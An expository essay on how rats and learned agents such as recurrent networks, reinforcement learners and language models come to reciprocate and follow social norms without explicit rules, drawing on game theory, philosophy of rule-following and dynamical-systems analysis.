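# How learned agents come to follow social norms without explicit rules

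## Norms, reciprocity, and the difference between fitting a rule and following one

Social norms are the informal standards that govern how members of a group treat one another, such as how close to stand, whether to return a favour, and what to do about somebody who never returns one. Most people keep to them without having learned them as rules, and many could not state them. Some animals also return favours, and artificial neural networks can learn to cooperate from their own reward alone. Competing explanations of how an agent acquires such behaviour from experience fall into two families. The norm could arise from the dynamics of an agent coupled to its partners and surroundings, or from learned re-coding, which turns raw experience, and later the agent's own know-how, into a more usable form.

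Norway rats provide a simple case of reciprocity. Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, tested 24 females in a cage divided by wire mesh. A rat could pull a stick to move a tray that delivered an oat flake to its neighbour, but it got nothing itself. On four consecutive days, each test rat spent seven minutes beside a different stranger. In one condition the first three strangers fed it and the fourth did not, and in the other only the fourth did. On the fifth day the test rat met one of the four again and could now do the feeding. Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more food to a former helper than to a former non-helper. They waited a median of 7 seconds before first pulling for a helper and 107 seconds for a non-helper. The most recent stranger's behaviour made no detectable difference, so the rats were not just passing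 on the last treatment they had received.

Nobody gave these rats a rule, but they had been trained before the test. Each had fourteen sessions with a cage-mate in which pulling fed only the other rat and the two then swapped roles, with gaps that grew to 24 hours. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the habit the rats brought with them. Copying is a less likely explanation, since *Reciprocity*, a review of animal studies, describes controls in this food-exchange set-up against copying, general activity and differences in food intake.

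Kettler and colleagues call the behaviour direct reciprocity, which means helping someone who has helped you. They distinguish it from generalised reciprocity (helping anyone if someone has helped you) and indirect reciprocity (helping someone who has helped somebody else). Whether a rat that reciprocates is following a norm depends on what a norm is and what it takes to follow one.

### What makes a standard a social norm

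A social norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group maintain through their expectations and reactions. A sanction is any reaction that discourages or encourages behaviour, such as a frown, a fine or praise. An explicit rule is a standard stated in words or symbols that the agent consults when it acts. Some norms have a corresponding explicit rule, but many do not.

Some theorists define norms by behaviour alone. For the political scientist Robert Axelrod, a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and are punished when they do not. Such definitions are attractive because an outsider can check whether they are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) raises two difficulties for them. The first is that people regularly brush their teeth in the morning, but whether they do so doesn't depend on expecting others to do the same. This counts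 only against definitions based on regularity alone, since Axelrod's also requires punishment. The more serious difficulty comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 report that starving Ik hunters went out alone and avoided gifts so that they would not have to share. A norm of reciprocity shaped what they did, though an observer would have seen very little reciprocating.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by people's expectations. On her account, a person prefers to conform if they believe that enough others in the group conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think one ought to conform and may sanction those who do not (a normative expectation). In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) imagines the last person left on earth. A broken chair would still be a chair, but the norms of truth-telling and reciprocity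 would no longer exist, because nobody else would be left to hold the beliefs that sustained them. These conditions also separate social norms from moral ones. A person can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier cannot excuse an atrocity by saying that other soldiers did it too.

A convention, such as driving on the left, also depends on expectations, but everyone's interests align. Once a driver expects others to keep left, keeping left is the best choice. With a social norm, expecting everyone else to cooperate can instead be a reason to cheat, since a cheater benefits greatly from others' cooperation. Sanctions therefore matter much more to norms than to conventions.

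Bicchieri's account is hard to use for comparing people with rats or machines because it requires beliefs about other people's beliefs. She does allow that people apply familiar norms automatically, as default rules, without thinking about sanctions. Detel (2008), in *On the Concept of Basic Social Norms*, goes further and gives an account that doesn't require language. He says one creature corrects another when it treats the other in a way that makes conforming behaviour more likely in future. The correction is a sanction if it works by provoking a good or bad evaluation in the other, through affect or feeling. A basic social norm is a practice that a community hands down by such sanctions. Detel's account still requires creatures with drives and emotions, which probably includes rats and leaves open whether neural networks qualify. A comparison across people, rats and machines has to define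 "expectation" broadly, as anything in the agent that anticipates what others will do and changes what the agent does.

### Favours as a game

The standard model of exchanged favours is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) uses a version in which two players each choose whether to do the other a favour (cooperate) or withhold it (defect). A player who receives a favour without giving one scores 5, and a player who gives without receiving scores 0. If both give, each scores 3, and if neither does, each scores 1. Defecting always scores more than cooperating, 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

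Repetition changes the calculation because a player can make the next move depend on the last. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates first and then repeats the partner's last move. A player using win-stay, lose-shift also cooperates first, by custom, and then cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the last round. This is the same as keeping the last move after scoring 5 or 3 and switching after scoring 1 or 0, which explains the strategy's name.

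| Own last move | Partner's last move | Points | Tit-for-tat now plays | Win-stay, lose-shift now plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | cooperate | cooperate |
| cooperate | defect | 0 | defect | defect |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | cooperate | defect |
| defect | defect | 1 | defect | cooperate |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift differ only after a round in which the player itself defected. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round until another accident. After the same accident, two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect for one round and then cooperate again. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat loses only the opening round, while win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round and scores 0 in those rounds.

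Whether reciprocity is worthwhile depends on δ, the probability that another round follows. Against a tit-for-tat partner, steady cooperation yields 3/(1 − δ) in total and permanent defection yields 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is better when δ exceeds 1/2. A more tempting deviation is to defect once, then cooperate and accept one round of retaliation. That yields 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so cooperation is better only if 3 + 3δ > 5, which means δ above 2/3. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the same threshold and attributes it to the fact that tit-for-tat retaliates for only one round. It also finds that a player whose policy ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection, and that one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat.

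Learners may not find cooperation even when it can be stable. Bendor and Swistak note that when the future matters enough, any amount of cooperation from none to complete can be an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) analyses populations of learning agents that react to a partner's last move. If the starting population meets one condition, every learning step moves every agent towards tit-for-tat. A corresponding condition leads the whole population to permanent defection, and some starting populations meet neither condition.

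A pair of tit-for-tat players is at best a borderline case of a social norm. Bendor and Swistak reserve the term for rules with third-party sanctions, where A punishes B for what B did to C. They regard anything less as a private matter between two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma the same move serves as both the behaviour and the sanction, so a defection that breaks the norm looks identical to one that punishes a breach.

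Third-party judgement is clearer evidence of a norm than two-party reciprocity. An onlooker who took no part in the exchange has no injury of her own to repay, so if she turns against the cheat, her reaction suggests a standard that covers more than how she herself is treated. Her reaction may still be self-interested. Bendor and Swistak's main result is that strategies with third-party enforcement are necessary to keep behaviour stable in a group, even among agents who pursue their own payoffs. Two-party reciprocity is still the more common test because it is much easier to set up and score.

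### What a network is, and one that learned to cooperate

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes on the result. The numbers the units produce for a given input are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights usually stay fixed after training. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would alter a score, nudges all the weights in the direction that improves it, and repeats this a very large number of times.

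A recurrent network combines each new input xₜ with its own previous internal activity hₜ₋₁, by a formula such as hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b), where W, U and b hold the weights and f is a non-linear function. The activity h carried from one step to the next is called the hidden state. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, xₜ might encode both players' moves in the last round, and a final unit might turn hₜ into a probability of cooperating. Such a network could play tit-for-tat using xₜ alone, but it could also keep a record of a defection in h and retaliate for fifty rounds.

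In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a number called the reward, but nobody shows it the right move. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The network's policy is the resulting mapping from what it has observed to the probabilities of its actions.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Most current models are transformers, which draw on activations for all the earlier words in the context window instead of compressing them into a single hidden state. Developers then usually train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning. A model's know-how can be knowledge in weights, which was fixed by training, or knowledge in context, which comes from the text or history it is currently processing.

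Both kinds appear in an experiment by a Google team. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, each for its own reward only. Each network played half its games against another learner and half against fixed opponents. A fixed opponent was defined by its probability of cooperating on the opening move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners were not told which kind of opponent they faced, and they came to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the fixed opponents, or told the learners whom they were facing, the learners ended up defecting against one another.

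Weis and colleagues explain the result by a chain of pressures, and they tested the links separately. Varied opponents force a learner to work out in context what kind of opponent it faces and to adapt within the game. Adapting leaves it open to extortion, because a partner can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. This is good evidence that cooperation can arise with no rule supplied, but it is little evidence about norms. The study does not show that the learners play tit-for-tat, and a third party never enters the game. The training pool still offers a useful contrast between the fixed opponents, which run on a short table of instructions that a person could read out, and the learners, which have only weights and a history.

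### Why following cannot always mean consulting a rule

An agent conforms to a norm when it behaves as the norm requires, and follows the norm when it behaves that way because the norm requires it. A driver whose failing engine keeps the car within the speed limit conforms to the limit but does not follow it.

The obvious account of the difference is that the follower has the rule in mind and consults it. A regress argument found in Wittgenstein and Sellars shows that this cannot be right in every case:

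1. To follow a rule an agent must apply it to the case at hand, and it is possible to apply a rule wrongly.
2. Suppose that applying any rule correctly always requires consulting a further rule about how to apply it.
3. The further rule also needs applying, so by the second premise it requires yet another, and so on without end.
4. No agent can consult endlessly many rules before acting.
5. Agents do sometimes follow rules.

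So people sometimes apply a rule without consulting another rule. Wittgenstein makes this point about an inner voice that tells him what to do, asking "how do I know how I am to obey it?" Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, uses Sellars's version of the point, that nobody could learn a first language by studying a statement of its rules, because understanding the statement already requires a language. Huemer adds that native speakers conform to many grammatical rules they mostly cannot state, while foreign learners can often recite rules they still break.

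The argument is sound but easy to overrate. It shows that applying a rule cannot always depend on consulting a further rule, but an inner representation could still guide action directly, without further interpretation. Psychologists disagree about what that representation might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists several candidates: sentence-like rules in the head (whose format the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has questioned), models that guide skilled action, and stored maps of what an environment rewards. Some norms may not be represented in any single mind and may instead emerge from repeated interaction. The philosopher Paul Churchland's case against stored moral rules belongs to the same dispute. Detel thinks talk of following a rule implicitly is "senseless" and reserves the word "rule" for standards that speakers learn by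 being told. His disagreement is partly about the word, since he agrees that norms can guide creatures that have no such rules.

### Why behaviour does not settle which rule an agent follows

If consulting a rule is not what makes the difference, perhaps the pattern of behaviour is. The argument against this, which Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982, runs as follows:

1. Everything an agent has done so far is a finite list of responses.
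2. For any finite list there are many rules that agree on every item in it and disagree about later cases.
3. So the list does not determine which of these rules the agent has been following.
4. The agent also has dispositions, which reach beyond the list. But a disposition settles only what the agent would do, and a rule settles what it should do.

Neither past behaviour nor dispositions can by themselves determine which rule an agent follows. In Kripke's example, someone has never added numbers as large as 57, so nothing they have done rules out a different function that matches addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 for everything else.

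In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a hundred rounds of unbroken mutual cooperation fit tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, and unconditional cooperation. Bendor and Swistak describe two players who each open with defection and then copy the other, while believing that the other always defects. Both would return cooperation, but neither offers it first, so neither can learn from the game that its belief is wrong.

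Experiments can reduce the practical part of this difficulty. A researcher can insert an unexpected defection into the game and watch the next two moves, or test a network on as many invented histories as needed. But no amount of testing can refute premise 4. Suppose a network plays tit-for-tat except that it defects in round 37 whatever has happened. It may be making a mistake in that round or correctly following the rule "tit-for-tat, except in round 37". Its dispositions will always fit the odd rule perfectly, because that rule is just a description of them. Adding punishment does not by itself solve the problem. As Detel reports, the philosopher Robert Brandom holds that a pattern of punishing is one more regularity, and just as many rules fit it.

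Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, asks how creatures like us, but without the ability to follow rules, might come to have it. First they become sensitised to instances of some property, as a conditioned animal does. They also act jointly, which makes them aware of the class of instances as a thing in its own right. They teach and learn from one another too, and when two of them sort a case differently, they can take the disagreement to show that at least one of them is not working properly. This last step is meant to supply a difference between what someone does and what is correct, which dispositions alone do not provide. One critic has suggested that the story is circular, because treating a disagreement as an error may already be a way of following a rule, and Pettit offers the 2023 version partly in reply. Even if the objection holds, the proposal gives researchers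 something to observe, namely whether agents treat divergence as a fault to correct or merely as a difference.

Pettit also explains how acting from habit can count as following a rule. A cowboy who ambles behind the herd, singing, still controls where it goes, provided he would notice a stray and turn it back. Habits can be under the same kind of control, which Pettit calls standby control. Someone who takes a pepper for a tomato acts from habit, but the first bite prompts a closer look.

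In a 1974 passage quoted in the blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule*, Sellars calls behaviour pattern-governed when it shows a pattern because selective reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to produce it, and not because anyone intended the pattern. Evolution can also produce such behaviour. Each step of a honeybee's waggle dance occurs because of its place in the dance, although no bee has the whole dance in mind. The phrase "selectively reinforced" could also describe reinforcement learning, and a trained network's cooperation is at least pattern-governed, because training favoured it. Huemer argues that the bees do not follow a rule, because they do not correct errors or violations and do not adapt the dance to new situations. He concedes that this is a conjecture about bees, but his test is usable even if he is wrong about them.

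### Four marks of following

Four observable signs help distinguish following a rule from just conforming to it. None of them is proof, and an agent can show each to varying degrees.

The first is sensitivity to the right facts. A follower's behaviour changes when facts that matter to the norm change, but not when other facts do. The rats do well here. Their behaviour depended on the particular partner's earlier help, and neither the day of the meeting nor the behaviour of the latest stranger made a detectable difference.

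The next test is transfer to new cases, which a memorised list of responses cannot produce. *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help* (2024) reports that rats worked together more often, and sooner, with partners that had freed them from a tube. Those partners had then also cooperated in the joint task, so the rescue may not explain the whole preference. Huemer proposes a stricter test. He borrows an example of birds that have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous. A starving bird that turns away from a harmless yellow one is acting correctly by its inherited pattern, even though this is the wrong move in its situation. Huemer argues that a genuine rule-follower could see the difference and break the rule on purpose.

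The third mark of following a rule is correction after error, which is also the easiest to misread. When a trainer adjusts a network's weights after a bad move, it is the trainer who applies the standard. An agent that returns to the norm unaided after a slip would be better evidence, but even that can mislead. Two win-stay, lose-shift players resume cooperating after a slip, although neither has registered a mistake.

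The fourth mark is responding to others' violations. Retaliation against one's own partner is weak evidence because the punishing move is also the selfish one. A reaction to a violation against another agent is much stronger evidence. The rats in Kettler and colleagues' test had no chance to show such a reaction, since each knew only how its partners had treated it.

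## The dynamical account: reciprocity as a pattern in coupled agents

The four marks of following describe an agent's behaviour, not what produces it inside the agent. There may be nothing inside the agent that corresponds to the norm. On the dynamical account, the agent stores no rule such as "return favours". Its partner's moves change its internal state, its own moves change the partner's state, and reciprocity is the pattern that results. A researcher explains the behaviour by writing down how the states change and showing that the pattern follows.

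### States, coupling and attractors

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, called its state space, and a law that determines how one state leads to the next. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that the system moves towards and returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin.

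Two systems are coupled when the state of each affects how the other changes. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) models an agent and its environment as coupled systems that together produce the agent's behavior. For a reciprocating agent, the most important part of the environment is another agent.

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on past conditions as well as current ones. Scott Kelso's experiments on finger movements are a standard human example. People who wag their index fingers slowly can move them in step or in opposition. As they speed up, the opposed pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into step. When they slow down again, the opposed pattern becomes possible only at a speed somewhat below the one at which it broke down. Between those two speeds, the pattern depends on what the fingers were doing before.

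In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Beer analysed a simulated agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds. The agent moves left and right beneath falling objects, senses them along seven rays, and is controlled by a recurrent network of 14 neurons. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks for this task, and the best one scored 97% on 10,000 random trials. Beer found no circle detector or corner detector in it. The agent's behaviour depended on an object's width, but no combination of neurons seemed to represent width either. The choice between catching and avoiding built up gradually while the agent scanned back and forth, so it depended on the agent's movement and the object's fall as much as on the network. This suggests that an agent can sort things into kinds without an internal label for each kind, though the evidence comes from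 one agent on one task, and Beer had not yet checked whether other evolved agents solve the problem in the same way.

### A reciprocating agent with one number inside

A much smaller agent is enough to show how the account works for reciprocity. Its whole internal state is one number, h, and after each round of the prisoner's dilemma it updates that number by

h(next) = tanh(2h + p),

where p is +1 if the partner cooperated and −1 if the partner defected. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The agent cooperates when h is above 0 and defects otherwise. This is a recurrent network with a single unit, whose own last value feeds back with a weight of 2.

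With a partner who always cooperates, h settles at about 0.995. If the partner then starts to defect, h falls to 0.757, 0.474 and −0.053 after the first three defections. The agent therefore keeps cooperating after two defections and retaliates after the third. The equation is symmetrical, so an agent that has settled into defection, at −0.995, needs three cooperative moves from its partner before it cooperates again.

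The agent stores no count. The number of defections it forgives follows from the feedback weight, and other weights give other behaviour:

| Feedback weight | Settled h | After 1 defection | After 2 | After 3 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | copies the partner's last move |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.45 | −0.32 | −0.90 | forgives one |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.05 | forgives two |
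| 3 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | never retaliates |

At a weight of 0, the agent plays tit-for-tat, provided it opens by cooperating. At a weight of 3, h levels off near 0.952 however long the partner defects, and an agent that has settled into defection keeps defecting even when its partner cooperates. When the partner constantly defects, the agent has a single attractor, in defection, at weights below about 2.62 and two attractors at weights above that. When there are two, the agent stays near the one where it started. This change is a bifurcation, in which a small shift in a parameter creates or destroys an attractor.

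With a weight of 2, then, forgiveness only delays the agent's move to a new attractor. True hysteresis appears in the same agent when the signal is weaker. If the partner can cooperate by degrees and p falls slowly from +1, the agent keeps cooperating until p drops below about −0.53. As p rises again, the agent keeps defecting until p exceeds about +0.53. If the two stop meeting, p is 0, and h stays near 0.957 or −0.957 for as long as the break lasts. A break that begins straight after the third defection strengthens the retaliation, because h drifts from −0.053 to −0.957 without further provocation.

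Two of these agents together can recover from a short run of accidental defections but not from a longer one, a pattern that neither shows with a partner who always makes the same move. If both are cooperating steadily and one defects by accident, the other's state dips to 0.757 and recovers, whereas two tit-for-tat players would begin taking turns to defect. Two accidents in a row also pass without retaliation, and three bring a single retaliatory move before both resume cooperating. After four in a row, cooperation never returns. By then the wronged agent's state has fallen to −0.80, and it would need three cooperative moves to recover. It gets only two before its own retaliation pushes its partner's state below zero, after which each agent's defection keeps the other defecting.

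Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are thus both attractors of the pair, although each agent has only one attractor when its partner's behavior never changes. Two identical agents can be in either state, and inspecting their weights would not show which. This is the best reason for treating reciprocity as a property of the coupling rather than of the agents.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

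We were free to choose the weight in this example. An agent that has to find its own weights by trial and error faces a problem, which we can show with a little calculus.

Let a be the probability that a learner cooperates and b the probability that its partner does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the learner's expected score in a round is 3ab + 5(1 − a)b + (1 − a)(1 − b). Differentiating with respect to a gives −(1 + b), so becoming more cooperative always lowers the learner's expected score in the current round, at a rate of between 1 and 2 points per unit increase in a.

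The partner's reply can repay that cost. Suppose a cooperative move makes the partner more likely to cooperate next time, by an amount r, than a defection would. Each unit of extra cooperation from the partner is worth 4 − a points to the learner. Counting only the next round, and with δ as the probability that there is one, cooperating pays when

δr(4 − a) > 1 + b.

Against a tit-for-tat player, once both players are cooperating steadily, a, b and r are all 1, and the condition becomes δ > 2/3, the usual threshold for that strategy. For two untrained networks that each cooperate half the time, r must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43, even if the game is certain to continue. Untrained networks hardly react to each other, so r is too low and both learn to defect.

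Either learner could give its partner a reason to cooperate by becoming more reactive to its partner's moves. But the partner would learn to cooperate only at a later weight update, after the current game is over. An independent learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, so its training gives it no credit for changing what the partner will learn.

### Learners that allow for the partner's response

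In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a direct remedy, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). Suppose two learners have weights θ₁ and θ₂ and expected scores J₁ and J₂. An independent learner changes θ₁ to improve J₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner changes θ₁ to improve J₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead, where Δθ₂ is the update it expects its partner to make next to improve J₂. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the calculation includes the benefit of giving the partner a reason to cooperate.

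*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) compares LOLA with other methods, including the paper's own, whose agents are called Reciprocators. In the paper's version of the game, steady mutual cooperation scores −1 and steady mutual defection scores −2.

| Pairing | First learner's score | Second learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| independent with independent | −1.98 | −1.98 |
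| LOLA with LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| LOLA with independent | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Reciprocator with independent | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Model-Free Opponent Shaping with independent | −0.65 | −1.88 |

The last row shows that taking account of a partner's learning is as useful for exploiting the partner as for reciprocating. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a method from 2022, practises over many complete training runs of its opponent and learns how to steer them. Against an independent learner, it scored higher than it would have under mutual cooperation and left its partner little better off than under mutual defection. LOLA has a practical weakness too, because it needs access to the partner's weights or gradients and did much worse when it had to estimate them.

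A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of influence instead of predicting its partner's update. A move's influence is how much it raises or lowers the other agent's expected score, compared with the mover's usual behaviour. Each round, the Reciprocator adds its partner's influence on it to the balance and subtracts its own influence on the partner. It then receives a bonus, on top of its game score, equal to the existing balance multiplied by the influence of its current move. The bonus is therefore positive when it helps a partner whose balance is positive or harms one whose balance is negative.

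This bonus comes close to writing reciprocity into the reward, so Reciprocators do not discover the norm unaided. The independent learner paired with a Reciprocator in the fourth row received only its own score as reward, yet it learned to cooperate because its partner reciprocated.

A representative run from sampled games also shows why it helps to describe the pair's dynamics. The Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell in cycles, which a description of either agent's policy at one moment would miss. Zhou and colleagues suggest that once the independent learner became predictable, its moves no longer counted as influence, so the bonus faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner. Exploitation upset the balance, the partner defected more, the bonus returned, and cooperation recovered.

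The networks that Weis and colleagues trained learned to cooperate without such a bonus or a formula for the partner's next update. The problem of delayed credit suggests why it mattered that they adapted during the game. When a learner adapts during the game, it responds while its partner is still collecting points, so ordinary reward gives the partner credit for having influenced it.

All these methods deal with two parties. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, added public reputations. In each encounter, a donor chooses how much to give, and the recipient gains more than the donor loses. The recipient then adds a rating to the donor's record, which later donors consult. The donor's later gain from giving more therefore depends on how much the extra gift improves its reputation and how strongly later donors respond to reputation. The learner fits models of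 the other agents to public observations and uses those models to calculate the whole chain of effects.

Lin and colleagues placed a single learner in a population that already followed a norm. One such norm, stern judging, approves of helping those in good standing and refusing those in bad standing, and disapproves of the reverse. The learner had to decide how much to give and how to rate others, and it reached 99% of the score that full cooperation would bring. Four comparison methods settled on a single response wherever the task required different responses to different cases.

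The result is about how a newcomer learns an existing norm, because the rest of the population followed it from the start and never changed. It includes the wider group that two-player games leave out. But the learner's ratings of others served its own future income, and its success does not show that it treated anyone's conduct as wrong.

### Whether the behaviour is really a small program

A critic can reply that the one-number agent does contain a rule, written in an unfamiliar notation. The obvious candidate is "defect after three defections in a row, then cooperate after three cooperative moves in a row". This rule fits the settled cases but fails when the partner cooperates straight after the third defection. In that case h jumps from −0.053 to 0.714, and the agent cooperates at once instead of waiting for three cooperative moves. A simpler rule, "defect only if the partner's last three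 moves were all defections", fits that case but fails if the partner then defects twice more. Those two defections take h to −0.19 and the agent defects, although one of the partner's last three moves was cooperative.

The critic can always write a longer program, because any fixed number of rounds has only finitely many histories, and some program with enough internal states matches the agent on all of them. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, shows that finding such a program can be quite easy. Crayton gave a mid-sized DeepSeek language model the weights of recurrent networks that played repeated two-player games, each with 1,218 weights, and asked for the state machine that each network implemented. A state machine is a short table of states, with an action for each state and a next state for each move by the opponent. The language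 model had no tools and no feedback. Crayton checked its answers against the networks on every sequence of opponent moves up to length ten, and 62 of 66 replies gave a correct machine. Accuracy did not measurably fall when Crayton shuffled and rescaled the units so that their arrangement gave no clues.

The language model usually failed to repair faulty networks. Crayton took six networks that played well, altered one output in each so that changing two weights would correct the fault, and tested the model on each network three times. The model fixed the network in 4 of the 18 replies and correctly identified the first wrong move in 5. Its typical patch changed only one weight. A clearer description of the fault raised that to two but did not increase the number of successful repairs.

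Crayton's results are strong evidence that a language model can read small networks of this kind as programs. They are weaker evidence that networks which learn reciprocity contain programs, because Crayton either compiled a state machine into each network's weights or trained the network to imitate one. None of the networks learned by playing for reward. The failed repairs do not support the dynamical account either. A two-weight correction existed in each case, so the failures reflect the language model's limits and do not show that the policy was spread throughout the weights.

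There are good reasons to think that a program recoverable from a network need not be a rule the network represents. Crayton also ran a simple search that had no access to the weights. It was given only the number of states to look for, and could query what a network would do in chosen situations. With 16 queries it recovered 5 of 8 machines, and with 256 it recovered all 8. If behaviour alone is enough to recover the program, then having a recoverable program is a property of the behaviour, and a device with no representations could have it. *Explanation, Representation and the Dynamical Hypothesis* (2001) argues more generally that systematic behaviour does not show that an agent contains anything like the symbols of a computer program. It suggests treating linguistic structures as targets for a developing brain. A norm stated in words could likewise be the target of someone's upbringing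 without being represented as a sentence in their head.

A better test is whether a researcher can change part of the agent the way one changes a term in a rule. If a program forgives two defections, changing its 2 to a 3 makes it forgive three. But raising the one-number agent's feedback weight from 2 to 3 produces an agent that never retaliates. The weight determines how much the agent forgives, but it does not stand for a number of defections. Some networks might well pass this test, especially those into which Crayton compiled a visible state machine, and it would then be reasonable to say that they represent the policy. They still would not have an explicit rule, because they do not consult a statement of it.

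The critic is right on one important point. Dynamics and programs are compatible in principle, because Beer counts finite state machines as dynamical systems. *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, a later essay by Beer, adds that the mathematical idea alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. "Reciprocity is dynamical" is therefore not yet an explanation. A claim about a particular agent can be an explanation if it specifies what the state is and makes a prediction, for example that one cooperative move will end a retaliation that has just begun but not one that has lasted for several rounds.

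### Norms about what is absent or abstract

Beer's falling circles were always in view, whereas norms often concern absent things, such as a favour from last year or a promise to someone who has since died. Clark and Toribio, in *Doing without representing?* (1994), argued that the early successes of anti-representational models came from problems where the environment supplied the signal the agent needed. They contrasted these with "representation-hungry" problems, in which the agent responds to something absent or to something abstract, whose instances share no simple physical feature.

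One of Clark and Toribio's examples concerns macaques. Macaques who groom a high-ranking female tend to get her support in fights, and other macaques avoid contests with those they have seen grooming her, long after the grooming has ended. This caution is hard to explain unless the animals keep some record of who groomed whom. Without ruling out another explanation, Clark and Toribio objected that nobody had provided one, and that success with simpler tasks did not justify giving up representation in general.

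The dynamical account explains how reciprocity survives a partner's absence more easily than how an agent tells partners apart. Beer points out that an agent needs only internal state for its past to affect its present behaviour, and few people would call every internal state a representation. The one-number agent, for example, stays cooperative or hostile through a break of any length. But because it has only a single h, it would treat a stranger according to how the last partner had behaved, and the rats that Kettler and colleagues tested did better than that. Direct reciprocity with several partners requires a separate lasting state for each one and a way to select the right state when they meet. Such a set of states is close to what most people mean by a record of who did what.

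The record can be outside the agent. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, argues that the challenge assumes an environment that offers no information about absent things, while real environments usually offer plenty. A traveller who has never seen Milan can get from the airport to the cathedral by following signs, reading maps and asking people. Norms have similar supports in account books, gossip and the reputations in Lin and colleagues' game. Facchin allows that the traveller may have mental representations, but argues that the cathedral's absence does not prove it. Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, also leave the question open, for a different reason. They hold that whether thought about absent things needs representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition need them.

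Abstract categories are harder for the dynamical account to explain. A refused lift, an unpaid loan and a secret passed on have no obvious physical feature in common, yet each can be a failure to reciprocate. Facchin replies that systems without representations can respond to abstract categories, and cites a robot cricket that finds singing males because its body responds to almost no other sound. This reply works for categories that a simple filter can pick out, but it is much less convincing for betrayal, which can take almost any physical form. The one-number agent avoids the difficulty only because its input is already sorted into +1 and −1. Its equation describes what happens after the agent recognises a defection, but doesn't explain how the agent recognises it.

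### Where transformers strain the account

The dynamical account fits recurrent networks because their hidden state changes with every round. A transformer has no such state, and developers usually keep its weights frozen during use, so past rounds affect its behavior only through the transcript it takes as input at each move.

Frozen weights alone are not a serious problem for the dynamical account. Weis and colleagues trained a network only against fixed opponents, then froze its weights. During each game, the frozen network inferred its opponent's strategy and shifted to the best reply. A second network, trained against the frozen one, learned to exploit this flexibility and took the larger share of the points. Weis and colleagues call their networks sequence models, a class that includes both transformers and recurrent networks. Two language models in conversation are also coupled in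 the ordinary sense, since each one's output becomes part of the other's input. A researcher can insert a defection and see whether the pair returns to cooperation, whatever the models' internal workings.

The difficulty is that a transformer stores past defections differently from the one-number agent. The one-number agent overwrites h each round, so an old defection survives only as part of a value that also reflects every later round. A transformer keeps the defection as a separate entry in its context. Three differences in behaviour should follow. First, deleting the line that records the defection should remove its effect completely, while no comparable deletion is possible in h. Second, a fresh copy of the model that has never played should show the same tendencies when given the same transcript. Third, a defection that has dropped out of the context window can have no further effect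 unless later text reflects it, so forgiveness could come suddenly, at a point unrelated to the partner's conduct.

Dynamical terms can correctly describe the transcript as the state and the addition of a line as the law of change, but this is uninformative because it applies equally to any program that reads a growing file. It also weakens the idea of an attractor, since returning after a small disturbance requires some measure of the distance between states. Two transcripts that differ by one word may be almost equivalent or may describe opposite events.

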